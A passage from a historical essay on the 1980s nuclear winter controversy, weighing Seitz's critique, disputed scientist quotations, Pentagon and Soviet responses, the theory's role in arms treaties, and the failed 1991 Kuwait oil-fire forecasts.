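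Seitz mocked the TTAPS model as a "bone-dry billiard ball", with no oceans or continents, under constant sunlight at one-third strength. The description was mostly accurate, but TTAPS had said their model was one-dimensional, and newer models had dealt with many of its limitations by 1986.

He also compared the calculation to 40 coin tosses that must all come up heads, and said the odds approached those of being dealt a royal flush. The odds of 40 heads are about one in a trillion, or about 1.7 million times less likely than a royal flush. But the analogy fails because the calculation doesn't require every estimate to be exactly right. An estimate of the amount of fuel in a city, for example, can be too high or too low, and such errors can cancel, as some did in the TTAPS calculation.

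Seitz wrote that the temperatures predicted in the newer results were warmer than the cool months in Palm Beach. His evidence was a talk in which Schneider gave July temperatures of upwards of 50°F (10°C) for the middle of America after a severe war, but January in Palm Beach averages about 19°C. Seitz also did not mention how a 10°C July would affect corn crops.

### Tracing the quotations

The most damaging part of the article was its quotations from eminent scientists, which undercut the impression of a consensus. In 1987 and 1988 Martin wrote to several of them to ask whether Seitz had quoted them correctly.

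| Scientist | Remark in Seitz's article | Reply to Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Freeman Dyson | "an absolutely atrocious piece of science" | Did not believe he had said it, but could not prove it |
| Richard Feynman | "I really don't think these guys know what they're talking about" | Could not remember whether the wording was accurate |
| Victor Weisskopf | "The science is terrible, but, perhaps the psychology is good" | Did not remember it; might have said "unreliable" |
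| Jonathan Katz | "Humbug" | Confirmed it |
| Michael McElroy | "They stacked the deck" | Did not answer |

Only Katz confirmed his remark, and the newspaper article placed him at the wrong university. Seitz's collection is therefore weak evidence of what leading physicists thought, though it may not be invented. Weisskopf, who was quoted as calling the science terrible, told Martin that nuclear winter was unproven but "rather plausible", and that he had held this view at the time of the interview.

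Seitz also quotes Dyson as adding, "Who wants to be accused of being in favor of nuclear war?", and uses this to suggest that scientists were afraid to speak out. Dyson's denial removes the main support for that suggestion, and Teller, Singer, Maddox and Emanuel had all published their doubts in leading journals. Yet Seitz's reprint still introduces Feynman's remark as an established fact.

Seitz, citing the MIT physicist Kosta Tsipis, reported that an unnamed Soviet scientist had told the 1983 meeting, "You guys are fools," and had called such models toys. TTAPS replied in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal* that the transcript contained no such remark and that Tsipis "flatly denies the whole thing".

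Tsipis gave a different account in a memo of January 1987. He remembered a Russian scientist warning against using climate models as if the war would not disturb the atmosphere. But the discussion at that point concerned the one-dimensional model, and Tsipis thought Seitz had wrongly applied the comment to three-dimensional ones. When Sagan telephoned him, they agreed that this was too hard to explain to newspaper readers, so Sagan would say only that Tsipis denied discussing the three-dimensional model. In the printed letter, this was further reduced to a complete denial. Seitz later told Martin that a recording of Tsipis's remarks existed and that he himself had not confused the two kinds of model.

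By Tsipis's account, Seitz had misapplied a real technical objection, and TTAPS had denied that anyone raised it. TTAPS also cited a transcript that, according to Seitz, Sagan had repeatedly refused to release, so readers could not check it. TTAPS wrote that Weisskopf "forcefully" denied the quotation attributed to him, but he told Martin only that he did not remember it. Martin concludes that each side simplified the quotations in ways that helped its case.

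### The attack on Seitz's credentials

In an unpublished letter to *The National Interest*, Turco called Seitz "a stock investment consultant" who was "now dabbling in atmospheric physics". He said Seitz was not the principal author of any peer-reviewed scientific work. In the *Wall Street Journal*, TTAPS contrasted Seitz's record with their own, citing the American Physical Society's Leo Szilard Award, which they had shared with Crutzen and Birks.

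Martin found that Turco was wrong about Seitz on several points. Seitz had a faculty appointment at Harvard, had earlier been director of technology assessment at an investment firm, and had been the principal author of peer-reviewed work. None of this makes Seitz's article right, but Turco made the same kind of errors that the group accused Seitz of making.

The reply also denied the political argument but barely addressed it. TTAPS could have said that fear of nuclear war had motivated them and influenced which scenarios they emphasised, but that other laboratories had confirmed the basic physics. Martin explains that they didn't because their authority, which was backed by prestigious journals and scientific committees, depended on people seeing their work as separate from politics. Any admission would have weakened that authority, so it was safer to argue that Seitz was not a real scientist.

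Martin also criticises Seitz, who he says treated nuclear winter as virtually a conspiracy by supporters of the peace movement. Seitz said little about how his own support for American military strength might have shaped his reading of the evidence. Scientists who had criticised nuclear winter on technical grounds were not quick to defend him.

Attacks on credentials continued into 1990, when Turco dismissed both Rathjens and Seitz as "nonspecialists with political axes to grind". In the same interview, he said that he and Sagan were about to publish a book calling for each superpower to keep only a few hundred warheads.

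### How "autumn" became "exaggeration"

Jastrow was the founding director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and often appeared on television. In *The War Against "Star Wars"* (Jastrow, 1984), he argued for missile defence as an alternative to deterrence through "the threat of incinerating millions of Soviet civilians". That year he founded the George C. Marshall Institute with two other physicists, Frederick Seitz (a cousin of Russell) and William Nierenberg.

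In *From nuclear winter to climate change*, the historian Naomi Oreskes (2015) writes that the institute's first purpose was to defend Reagan's programme. Most American scientists and engineers opposed the programme, so the founders argued that the question was still open and that the media owed their side equal time. In the mid-1980s they used the same strategy against nuclear winter.

The milder forecasts of 1984 to 1986 gave critics useful material. According to the LitCharts summary of *Merchants of Doubt*, the 2010 book by Oreskes and Erik Conway, Jastrow accused the TTAPS scientists of deliberately exaggerating the danger by ignoring rain and the oceans. He also believed that opponents of missile defence were doing the Soviet Union's bidding. On this argument, the later forecasts of a milder "nuclear autumn" proved that the TTAPS scientists had deceived the public.

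But TTAPS had discussed the oceans in their paper and had included the removal of smoke by rain. Their mistakes were ordinary for a first calculation. One was to overestimate how much smoke rain would promptly remove, which made their forecast milder.

"Autumn" also warned of a danger to people far from the fighting, which Thompson and Schneider still considered serious. Russell Seitz quoted their statement that the original apocalyptic conclusions now had a "vanishingly low level of probability", but left out this warning. A later retrospective from the Independent Institute lists Schneider beside Seitz among those who found flaws in the hypothesis. Readers who saw only that list might not realize that Schneider still expected a large war to disrupt the climate.

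### Whose trust did the scientists lose?

Among scientists, the theory's reputation held up better during these years than that of its publicists. The American Physical Society gave the theory's proponents an award after the *Parade* campaign, and Martin judged in 1988 that they still had more scientific credibility than their critics. Oreskes and Conway, in a passage quoted in LitCharts' *Nuclear Winter Quotes in Merchants of Doubt*, say that the debate over the details was resolved, while the debate over how it was conducted in public "created a fair bit of animosity".

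Sagan drew much of that animosity. Smithsonian magazine reports that some scientists resented his use of his fame for advocacy, and people faulted him for strutting on television. The conservative columnist William F. Buckley Jr. called him "so arrogant he might have been confused with, well, me". An unnamed researcher told the *New York Times*, "It's nice to see these guys acting like scientists again," when the debate cooled in 1990.

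Officials could accept the finding and still ignore Sagan's advice. In March 1985 he debated Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, who argued that the best assurance against nuclear winter was "an effective deterrent force", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*. Perle did not need to call the science exaggerated, because he could have given the same answer to a forecast half as severe.

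Journalists were divided. Ten months after the *Christian Science Monitor* column and weeks after Seitz's article, a newspaper science column republished by Science Musings (1986) said further studies had "confirmed the broad outlines of the original work". Neither Martin nor the critics offer polling evidence that the public lost trust. Martin suspects that most people already believed a nuclear war would kill nearly everyone. If he is right, Sagan's warning told them little new, and Seitz would have had trouble reassuring them.

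Greater caution might not have protected the scientists from these attacks. SCOPE provides a rough test, since it used middle-ground assumptions and avoided spelling out policy. Seitz nevertheless seems to have been referring to SCOPE when he accused the "activist wing" of international science of publicising obsolete ecological modelling. The Marshall Institute's record also suggests that caution would have made little difference. bleu255's *1986 The National Interest fall issue with Russell Seitz* describes how the institute persuaded most public television stations not to show a documentary critical of missile defence, which opponents could criticise without predicting a nuclear winter. The institute later challenged climate scientists as well, as Lepore (2017) recounts in *The Atomic Origins of Climate Science*.

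Jastrow and Seitz, who disliked the implications for defence policy, would therefore probably have criticised even a modest forecast. Emanuel would have been less likely to complain about publicity, or Rathjens about misrepresentation, and Thompson and Schneider would have had no apocalyptic claim to retract. Seitz built much of his case on statements by these four men, and he could not have dismissed any of them as a defender of the build-up.

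## What Washington and Moscow did with the findings

The American government had its own calculations of nuclear winter before most of the public had heard of it. *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (Burr, 2024), a collection of declassified documents, describes an internal study that scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory finished in August 1983. The scientists considered a war with about 6,300 warheads and 5,300 Mt, close to the total yield of the TTAPS baseline. They found that smoke could cut the light reaching the surface of the Northern Hemisphere by 90 percent or more and cool continental areas by up to 30°C.

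The Pentagon had missed this effect, and some officials admitted it. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's adviser on nuclear weapons said that the department and scientists in general "ought to be a bit chagrined". Others in the administration saw the theory as a political attempt to promote arms control. But officials argued mostly about whether the findings should change policy.

### The Pentagon's answer to Congress

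Congress held its first hearing on the subject in September 1982, three months after Crutzen and Birks published their paper. Scouras and colleagues list further testimony by Sagan, other nuclear winter scientists and their critics in May, June and September 1984 and in March 1985. In 1984 Congress passed a law requiring the Secretary of Defense to review the science and evaluate what it meant for nuclear strategy, arms control and civil defence. He also had to explain how his department would act on the results and what the Soviet Union was doing with the research.

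In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Weinberger (1985) accepted most of the physical account, agreeing that smoke and dust from a major attack could spread over the hemisphere, block sunlight and cool the ground. But he had "very little confidence" that anyone could soon predict how much cooling there would be or how long it would last. He quoted an advisory panel that thought the evidence was consistent with either months of freezing or no long-term effects at all. He reasoned that the possibility of such effects made it even more important to prevent a nuclear war, and concluded that the existing means of doing so (deterrence, arms control and the Strategic Defense Initiative) "remain fundamentally sound".

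Weinberger argued that nothing needed to change because of the uncertainty, though Schell had argued from a similar uncertainty that nobody had the right to take the risk. Both conclusions depend on how likely the bad outcomes are and how much each policy would reduce them, which Weinberger did not assess in any detail.

Weinberger also applied the uncertainty unevenly. He thought scientists knew too little for the Pentagon to design new measures against the climatic effects, yet he credited existing programmes with reducing them. He wrote that over the previous 20 years the United States had cut its number of nuclear weapons by some 30 percent and their total yield by nearly a factor of four. It was also retiring older missiles such as the Titan, which might harm the climate more than their replacements. He had a fair point about the risk, since smaller warheads usually start smaller fires.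 But he acknowledged that these policies began before anyone was investigating the climatic effects, so they do not show that the findings influenced anyone.

On the most important variable, the burning of cities, he replied that American strategy "consciously does not target population". Sagan had already argued that military targets and cities are often in the same place. The General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, pointed out in its March 1986 report *Nuclear Winter* that the Pentagon had not addressed how many of its targets were in or near cities.

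Weinberger's report ran to 17 pages. Senator William Cohen, the Republican who had asked for it, doubted that anyone could have made the evaluation he wanted in that space. Burr also quotes George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, who called the report "mostly mush". Congress ordered a second report for March 1986, which key senators also found inadequate and which is still not publicly available. In a separate law, Congress said that the president should propose a joint study of nuclear winter to the Soviet Union. Scouras and colleagues describe this as a requirement, but the General Accounting Office calls it a "sense of the Congress" provision, which is a nonbinding statement of opinion.

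### Reagan and the missile shield

Reagan took nuclear winter more seriously than some of his officials did. Neil Kinnock, the leader of the British Labour Party and a critic of nuclear weapons, raised the subject when they met in February 1984. According to the secret American record of the meeting, which Burr reproduces, Reagan acknowledged that nuclear winter was "theoretically possible".

Reagan said much the same in public a year later, in an interview he gave the *New York Times* on 12 February 1985 (quoted in Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023, *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*). He said that many reputable scientists believed nobody would win a nuclear war, because "we would wipe out the earth as we know it". He recalled that volcanoes in the nineteenth century had brought snow in July. If one volcano could do that, he asked, "what are we talking about with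 the whole nuclear exchange"?

Sagan wanted the findings to persuade people that the superpowers should give up most of their warheads. Reagan, as Scouras and colleagues report, used them to justify the Strategic Defense Initiative. If the system kept cities from burning, it would protect the climate too. Weinberger went further, claiming that even a single layer of defences might do more for the atmosphere than any arms cut the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon.

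Weinberger gave no calculation, but a rough one is easy to make. His government was then proposing to cut each side's missile warheads by about a third. Suppose that each side has 10,000 warheads, that a war uses all of them, and that each produces the same amount of smoke. After a one-third cut, about 13,300 warheads explode. With no cut and an American shield that stops half of the Soviet warheads, 15,000 explode, because the shield doesn't stop American warheads from hitting the Soviet Union. The shield would prevent more smoke than the cut only if it stopped more than two-thirds of the Soviet warheads. Weinberger's claim would be stronger if both sides had shields or if a shield made war less likely, and weaker if the Soviet Union built more missiles to get through.

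Consultants hired by the Pentagon were less sure that missile defence would help. The Palomar Corporation spent a year studying the policy implications of nuclear winter for the Defense Nuclear Agency, and in September 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* described the results. Palomar noted that a missile defence would prevent some explosions, but that smoke and dust might blind its sensors. It added that a country whose defence helped it survive an attack might retaliate massively, which could cause the nuclear winter that the defence was supposed to prevent.

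Some of Palomar's other conclusions would have worried Sagan. A strike on the enemy's command centres needs far fewer warheads than a strike on its missile silos, so it raises less smoke and dust. Fear of nuclear winter could make such a "decapitating attack" more attractive, although the consultants also thought it might discourage a first strike altogether. The agency said the study did not represent official policy.

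### War plans and research money

Palomar found that American planners did not consider how much smoke or dust an attack would create. An official on the staff of the Joint Chiefs likewise told the General Accounting Office that planners counted only the damage from the immediate blast. Nobody had issued or planned new guidance in response to nuclear winter. The early decision to measure destruction by blast was still in force more than two years after the TTAPS paper.

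U.S. war planners continued to leave fire out of their damage estimates after the controversy had passed. By the late 1980s the physicist Harold Brode had developed models that could predict fire damage well enough for use in target planning. According to Burr, military officials declined to adopt them, partly to save money but mainly because they could already reach their assigned level of destruction without counting fire. Planners who chose not to estimate how much of a city would burn were unlikely to consider where the smoke would go.

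The administration held that research had to come before policy. An official in the White House science office told the General Accounting Office that assessments of the policy implications were four to five years away. The length of the wait depended partly on how much the government was willing to spend on the research.

The US government spent $3.5 million on nuclear winter research in fiscal year 1985. The committee that drafted a national research plan considered several options, the largest of which was $50 million in new money over five years. After a long review, the agencies added $2 million for 1986, a fifth of the yearly average under that option. This brought the total to $5.5 million. The Defense and Energy departments each contributed $2.5 million and the National Science Foundation contributed $500,000, all from their existing budgets.

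Large fires were among the greatest sources of uncertainty, and observing one could cost $400,000 to $1 million. The whole funding increase would have paid to observe two to five fires. The 1986 programme also left out research on crops and ecosystems, which White House officials considered secondary. Scientists who helped draft the plan worried that its coordinating committee had no control over the money.

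The White House science office objected to the auditors' draft. It said that discussing policy at all gave the theory more validity than it deserved, and it asked the auditors to delete the funding options because it had supplied them in confidence. The auditors refused both requests. They replied that nobody had asked them to keep the options secret during their research and that the options were already widely known.

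The U.S. government eventually studied crops when it reviewed SCOPE's second volume. The Department of Agriculture had asked for the review, and an interagency committee set up a group of agricultural and weather experts to carry it out. The group simulated corn and soybean growth and found a high chance of complete crop failure as far south as 36 degrees north, about the latitude of Nashville, if temperatures fell by 15°C for even one month of the growing season. The members thought SCOPE's worst case might be "a gross underestimation" of the effects on human populations. They wanted more attention to the destruction of dams, which would deprive farmers of irrigation, and to the disruption of food processing and distribution.

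Burr notes that this review, published in March 1988, went unnoticed at the time and that the White House apparently did not publicize it. Its support for the prediction of famine is the strongest official American endorsement of any of the original warnings. The review came three months after Reagan and Gorbachev signed their first treaty to eliminate nuclear missiles, so it cannot have influenced that treaty.

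### Soviet models and Soviet propaganda

Aleksandrov and Stenchikov had published the first three-dimensional simulation in 1983. Robock and colleagues describe a coarse model that divided the globe into blocks of 12 degrees of latitude by 15 degrees of longitude, with two layers of air, or 720 boxes for the entire atmosphere. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov ran it once, for 400 days, with 150 Tg of smoke and sunlight averaged over the year. The model could show winds carrying smoke around the world, and land temperatures still fell far below freezing despite the heat of the oceans. But it had too few boxes to show much about any particular region.

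The atmospheric physicist Georgy Golitsyn compared the smoke from a nuclear war with dust storms on Mars, as Sagan and his colleagues had done. He and two other scientists also reviewed the Soviet studies for the 1985 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

In a secret assessment of December 1984, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (CIA, 1984), American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet research on the subject had begun in 1983 and derived "almost entirely from US ideas, data, and models". A small group with little background in climatology did most of it at the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computer Center. The fastest Soviet scientific computer had less than a tenth of the effective speed of an American Cray. The Soviet government nevertheless presented the results as independent confirmation of the American findings.

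The assessment said it would not judge whether nuclear winter was scientifically valid, but then stated that the early American models used inputs that "grossly exaggerated" the effects of smoke. It also gave the smoke from the 100 Mt attack on cities as 130 trillion tons, about a million times too much, presumably because somebody wrote tons instead of grams. It was probably right on its main point, that the Soviet results were weak confirmation of the American ones, since both groups had used similar estimates of soot. But this does not show that the American results were wrong, and Livermore, which had no interest in helping Soviet propaganda, had got similar results.

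The Soviet government used the findings immediately. It officially held that nuclear winter was real and that its effects were certain and severe. The CIA described a large, well-coordinated Soviet campaign aimed first at scientists in other countries, who might then persuade Western publics and politicians that the American arsenal was already too large. Aleksandrov testified before the US Congress. According to the CIA assessment, Soviet scientists admitted in private that large uncertainties remained and that errors in their work had made the predicted outcomes worse.

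Soviet scientists also went well beyond their own calculations, often concluding that a nuclear war of any size would wipe out humanity or reduce it to below a prehistoric level. Weinberger cited such statements when he told Congress that Soviet scientists were hard to distinguish from propagandists on this subject. He also complained that they had repeatedly ignored an American request for data from large fires and from Soviet nuclear tests before 1963, which could have narrowed the uncertainties. The most extreme projection clearly did some harm here, because it gave an official who wanted to change nothing a good reason to discount the people making it.

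The CIA did not know whether anyone in the Soviet leadership believed the warnings, though it had heard that Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, had received a briefing. Its analysts reasoned that the theory conflicted with Soviet strategy, which relied on a massive first strike, so officials would probably demand a standard of proof that nobody could meet. They also noted that winds might make the cooling somewhat worse in the Soviet Union than in the United States. They suggested that a large increase in civil defence food stocks might be an early sign of real concern, which was a sensible test because storing a year's food costs far more than making a speech.

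In December 1984, analysts saw "little chance" that nuclear winter research would lead directly to major cuts in the Soviet arsenal. They were describing the Soviet leadership at the time, before Mikhail Gorbachev took power three months later.

Aleksandrov disappeared in 1985 while in Madrid for an international conference, and, as Burr notes, nobody has solved the case.

### The KGB claim

Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who had defected to the United States, made a stronger charge than propaganda in Pete Earley's 2008 book *Comrade J*. He told Earley, a journalist, that the KGB had created the nuclear winter story to stop NATO from deploying Pershing II missiles in Western Europe. By his account, the agency fed the contents of a false report by Soviet scientists to peace groups and to *Ambio*, the journal that published Crutzen and Birks.

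The dates do not fit well with the claim that Moscow invented the nuclear winter theory. The CIA dated the start of Soviet research to 1983, the year after the *Ambio* paper, and found that the ideas had spread from the United States to the Soviet Union. Its analysts were looking for Soviet manipulation and had recently debriefed a defector who knew the people and institutions involved. They reported that Moscow was exploiting the theory, but not that Moscow had invented it.

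Anyone who attributes nuclear winter to a KGB plot would also have to explain why Crutzen and Birks came to study smoke only through work on ozone and smog, and why TTAPS came to it through work on Martian dust and volcanoes. Tretyakov's story rests on his own word, and no document supports it.

Burr mentions a Soviet scientist, Vitalii Tsygichko, who said after the Cold War that Soviet military experts had reached similar findings during the 1970s. His testimony suggests an earlier Soviet interest, but it is also a recollection, and it supports Tretyakov less than it may seem to. If Soviet officers had privately calculated the same effect, they would have had reason to think it was real.

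The evidence supports the view that the Soviet state promoted the theory of nuclear winter, and the KGB may well have taken part, but it does not support the claim that the KGB invented the theory. KGB promotion would also not be evidence about how much soot a burning city produces.

### Did the findings help to cut the arsenals?

Robock and colleagues argue that Reagan and Gorbachev accepted the results, that nuclear winter theory helped end the arms race, and that the global arsenal has since shrunk by a factor of more than six. Several of them, including Toon of TTAPS, worked on the theory, and they say they were proud to have had a role.

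Their main evidence on the Soviet side is an interview Gorbachev gave to Salon (2000). He recalled that models by Russian and American scientists had shown that a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter extremely destructive to all life. He said that knowing this "was a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality", to act.

Scouras and colleagues, who work at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory that does much of its research for the US military, disagree. They found "no definitive evidence" that nuclear winter significantly affected either government's decision to pursue arms cuts, and they call it particularly speculative to treat the theory as a major factor in ending the Cold War. This conclusion is limited because historians rarely have definitive evidence for any single cause of such a large decision, and a lack of proof does not show that the theory had no influence.

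The historian Paul Rubinson, whose position falls between these two, argues that earlier historians were too quick to dismiss nuclear winter as a political movement. In his account, it influenced the American debate over nuclear weapons despite the quarrels about it, and it also resonated in the Soviet Union. Events in Washington support his claim about the American debate. Without nuclear winter, Congress would not have held these hearings or ordered two reports from the Pentagon, and Weinberger would not have had to explain in public what American strategy might do to the climate. But influence on the debate does not show that nuclear winter changed the American arsenal.

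To show that nuclear winter helped cause the cuts, a historian would want documents from the time in which leaders or their advisers gave it as a reason, evidence that someone's position changed after learning of it, and evidence that other causes do not explain the timing or form of that change equally well.

The documents show that Reagan knew about the theory and thought it might be true, but not that it changed his mind. He had proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983, before the TTAPS results became public. In October 1983, almost three weeks before Sagan's article in *Parade*, he watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". There is no comparable record from the time of nuclear winter affecting him.

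The chief evidence that the findings influenced Gorbachev is his own recollection, which he gave in an interview with Salon thirteen years after the first treaty. The interviewer had asked about his steps to reverse the arms race and then whether the environment needed equally daring ones. Nuclear winter closely connects the two subjects, so the question may have brought it to mind. Robock and colleagues quote his answer without the question.

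Gorbachev gave a different answer when Der Spiegel (2015) asked why he had changed Soviet military doctrine in 1986. He said that without nuclear disarmament, relations with the West would have remained a "lasting dead end" of mistrust and hostility. Asked whether economic trouble had also pushed him towards disarmament, he agreed that the burden of the arms race "did indeed play a role". These answers are compatible with the one from 2000, since he could have had several reasons, but they make it hard to say how much any one of them counted.

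Gorbachev probably knew the nuclear winter findings well, because Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had helped to start the Soviet research on it in 1983, became one of his advisers. *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021) describes how the American physicist Frank von Hippel worked with this group of advisers on ways to end the arms race. It presents the effort as part of a larger plan to reform the Soviet Union and bring it into the world economy. Velikhov's role does not show that the findings determined any of Gorbachev's decisions, and the wish for reform would have favoured disarmament without them.

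### The treaties of 1987 and 1991

The negotiating records of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of July 1991 are a better test of the findings' influence than memories. Weinberger summarised the US proposals for both treaties in his 1985 report. Reagan had announced both proposals before TTAPS published anything.

| | INF | START |
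|---|---|---|
| Original American proposal | Eliminate all longer-range intermediate missiles (November 1981) | 5,000 warheads on each side's ballistic missiles (May 1982) |
| Final treaty | Eliminated all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 4,900 warheads on each side's ballistic missiles, within a total limit of 6,000 |

The American position hardly moved on either point. On both, the Soviet Union eventually agreed to something close to what Washington had wanted before the nuclear winter theory appeared. If the theory had an effect, it must have been mainly in Moscow.

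The timing of events is mixed evidence on whether nuclear winter influenced arms talks. Soviet scientists joined the Washington conference by television link in early November 1983. About three weeks later, Soviet negotiators walked out of the INF talks because the first new American missiles had arrived in Europe. Negotiations resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took office. A year later, the General Accounting Office found "little to indicate" that nuclear winter had helped to restart them, but its report came too early to consider the decisions that followed.

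The largest concession came in February 1987, when Gorbachev stopped insisting that an INF agreement wait for limits on American missile defence. The climate research does not explain the timing. The forecasts had become milder by then, and Thompson and Schneider had rejected the threshold and the prospect of extinction the previous summer. Gorbachev may still have believed the more severe version, which remained the official Soviet position, but he had known about it for years.

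The terms of the treaties are also hard to explain by fear of nuclear winter, which would probably have led negotiators to begin with different limits. INF eliminated 2,692 missiles, a small part of the two arsenals, and let each side keep the nuclear devices from the missiles' warheads. START allowed the superpowers up to 12,000 warheads between them under its counting rules, six times the top of Sagan's threshold range. Neither treaty restricted attacks on cities, which mattered more to the amount of smoke than the number of warheads did.

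Other causes fit the treaties more closely than the nuclear winter findings do. INF removed the missiles that had alarmed people in Europe, including the Pershing IIs, which Soviet leaders feared could reach important targets within minutes. START reduced the large land-based missiles most useful for a first strike. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and needed better relations with the West for his reforms. His government also learned from the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986 how much trouble even one release of radioactive material could cause.

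Robock and colleagues reject one rival explanation, that the collapse of the Soviet Union ended the arms race, because the race was over by 1990 and the collapse came in 1991. They are right about the order of events, but economic strain and Gorbachev's reforms both came earlier and remain possible causes. Most of the sixfold reduction, however, came after 1991, when the Soviet collapse had removed much of the reason for keeping such large arsenals. The American stockpile had also been shrinking since the 1960s, as Weinberger's figures show.

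This record supports, at most, the claim that nuclear winter contributed to Moscow's decisions. Gorbachev had strong economic and diplomatic reasons to cut his arsenal, and nuclear winter gave him another, which he could share with American scientists and the American public. It may have made him more willing to accept that superiority in warheads was useless. To establish even that, historians would need Soviet records from 1985 to 1987 in which he or his advisers raised the subject while deciding what to offer.

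The Reagan Library's *Nuclear Winter or the Effects Of a Nuclear War* (2021) is a guide to the library's files on the subject. It lists four folders labelled "Nuclear Winter" kept by Keyworth and three kept by the National Security Council staff responsible for Soviet affairs. The library warns that some papers in the listed folders may still be closed to researchers.

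## The Kuwait oil fires and the loss of interest, 1991 to 2006

Nobody could check the nuclear winter forecasts without a nuclear war, but in January 1991 some of the same scientists made a related forecast that was tested within months. Iraq had occupied Kuwait and threatened to set fire to all 363 productive Kuwaiti oil wells.

### The forecast

Sagan described the possible consequences in *A Weapon Beyond Control*, published in the Los Angeles Times on 30 January 1991. He reasoned that burning wells would keep adding soot to the air while rain and settling removed it, so the amount aloft would level off once the two rates balanced. Sunlight would heat and lift the soot, helping it spread. By his calculation, the smoke might cover all of South Asia and perhaps 20 to 40 percent of the Northern Hemisphere. It would dim the sun about as much as the cloud from Tambora had in 1815. He expected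 frosts in spring and summer, and noted that one freezing night is enough to destroy Asia's rice crop.

He wrote that "we cannot be certain" of this, but thought the danger to the food supply of hundreds of millions of people was "likely enough that it should affect the war plans". He suggested that Iraq reconsider burning the wells and that the coalition against it avoid bombing large numbers of oil facilities.

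Sagan had been more definite on ABC's *Nightline* eight days earlier. Discover (1992) quotes him as saying that harvest failures and suffering like those after Tambora seemed "to be in the cards", especially for South Asia. Turco later complained that television drops all the contingencies and "you get saddled with one prediction". That fairly describes a two-minute interview, but Sagan also wrote about famine in the newspaper, where he had room for the contingencies.

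Turco's own forecast was milder. He thought the fires would produce less than 1 percent as much smoke as a full nuclear war, cool the Middle East by up to 5°F (about 3°C) and spread a layer of smoke over the hemisphere too thin to notice. The main worry was that cooling the Tibetan plateau by even a couple of degrees might shut off the monsoon rains. Each summer the plateau heats up and the air above it rises, which draws in wet air from the ocean.

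S. Fred Singer, who debated Sagan on *Nightline*, expected the smoke to rise only about 3,000 feet (900 m) and rain out within three to five days. Richard Small of Pacific-Sierra Research, a California think tank, assumed less smoke than Turco and predicted that most of it would rise about two miles (3 km). British and German teams simulated the smoke's spread in more detail and found local cooling but no effect on the monsoon.

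### What the aircraft measured

Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to 610 wells, storage tanks and refineries in February 1991. Two research aircraft flew through the smoke between 16 May and 12 June, when the fires were burning about 4.6 million barrels of oil a day. Hobbs and Radke published the results in *Science* a year later as *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*.

| Property | Measured | For comparison |
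|---|---|---|
| Greatest height of smoke | About 6 km | The stratosphere there begins at about 13 km |
| Soot emitted | 3,400 tons a day | About a twentieth of some worst-case forecasts |
| Share of burned fuel that became soot | 0.3 to 0.6% in the combined plumes; 1.6 and 2.8% in two burning pools of oil | 6% in the 1990 TTAPS update |
| Sunlight passing through the thickest smoke | About 10% | |
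| Temperature in Bahrain, 400 km away, in May | About 4°C below normal | Its coldest May in 35 years |

Sagan was right about what happens under dense smoke, and Hobbs and Radke agreed with him that parts of the Gulf had experienced a small-scale imitation of nuclear winter. But they concluded that the effects beyond the Gulf were probably small and the global effects insignificant. Singer was closer to the truth than Sagan, although the smoke rose several times higher than he expected. The monsoon did not disappear. (Rainfall in part of northern India was 60 percent below normal, and a Livermore meteorologist wondered whether smoke had made the rain fall further south, but he had only a simulation to go on.)

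Sagan's own reasoning shows how large the error was. If 3,400 tons of soot enter the air each day and each day's soot stays there for five days, the total in the air levels off at 17,000 tons. The TTAPS update had assumed 84 million tons after a nuclear war, about 5,000 times as much.

Firefighters put out the last fire on 6 November 1991, far sooner than early estimates, which ran up to three years. The fires' shorter duration doesn't explain why the forecast failed, since the aircraft took their measurements while most of the wells were still burning.

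### What the failure says about nuclear winter

The Kuwait oil fires provide very little evidence about how high a firestorm would carry smoke, because each burning well makes its own narrow plume, while a firestorm makes a single large one. As Small and others had predicted, the Kuwaiti plumes were too weak to rise through the layers of warm air that often lie low over the Gulf.

The Kuwait fires are more informative about smoke that starts low and rises because the sun heats it. Around noon, sunlight heated the Kuwaiti smoke at a rate of about 25°C per day, but the smoke rose only a little. A plume 40 km wide probably mixes with clean air more easily than a cloud covering a continent, so solar heating could still lift smoke after a nuclear war. But Sagan and Turco had also relied on this effect for Kuwait, where it lifted the smoke much less than they expected.

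The Kuwait fires also weakened one reason for thinking that rain would not remove soot from the air. Laboratory work had found that cloud droplets seldom form on kerosene soot, but in Kuwait they could form on most of the smoke particles. Hobbs and Radke attributed this to the nature of the fuel and to rapid chemical changes in the plume. Salt water came up with the oil, and salt made up about 30 percent of the smoke's mass. City fires would not have that salt water, but Randy Cofer of NASA told Discover that even a 1 percent impurity on a particle's surface can determine how it behaves in water.

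The low soot figures matter less than they seem to. Petroleum supplied 36 of the 105 Tg of soot in the 1990 estimate. Hobbs and Radke thought that most oil fires in a nuclear war would resemble burning pools more than burning wells. Replacing the estimate's 6 percent with their pool measurements lowers the soot from petroleum to between 10 and 17 Tg and the total to between 79 and 86 Tg, a cut of about a fifth to a quarter. The models of the time would still show a severe summer cooling with that much soot.

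The smoke was also less black than expected, but this is not evidence against nuclear winter. The combined plume scattered 50 to 60 percent of the sunlight it blocked and absorbed the rest. Recent nuclear winter calculations had assumed that smoke from cities would be slightly less black than this, scattering 60 to 65 percent.

I would expect the failure to lower a reader's confidence in the forecasters more than in the theory.

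Sagan and Turco overestimated how far the smoke would spread, while other teams using the same public information came closer. After Kuwait, Sagan and Turco's estimates of self-lifting smoke and of rain deserve more doubt, but the claim that dense smoke cools the area beneath it does not.

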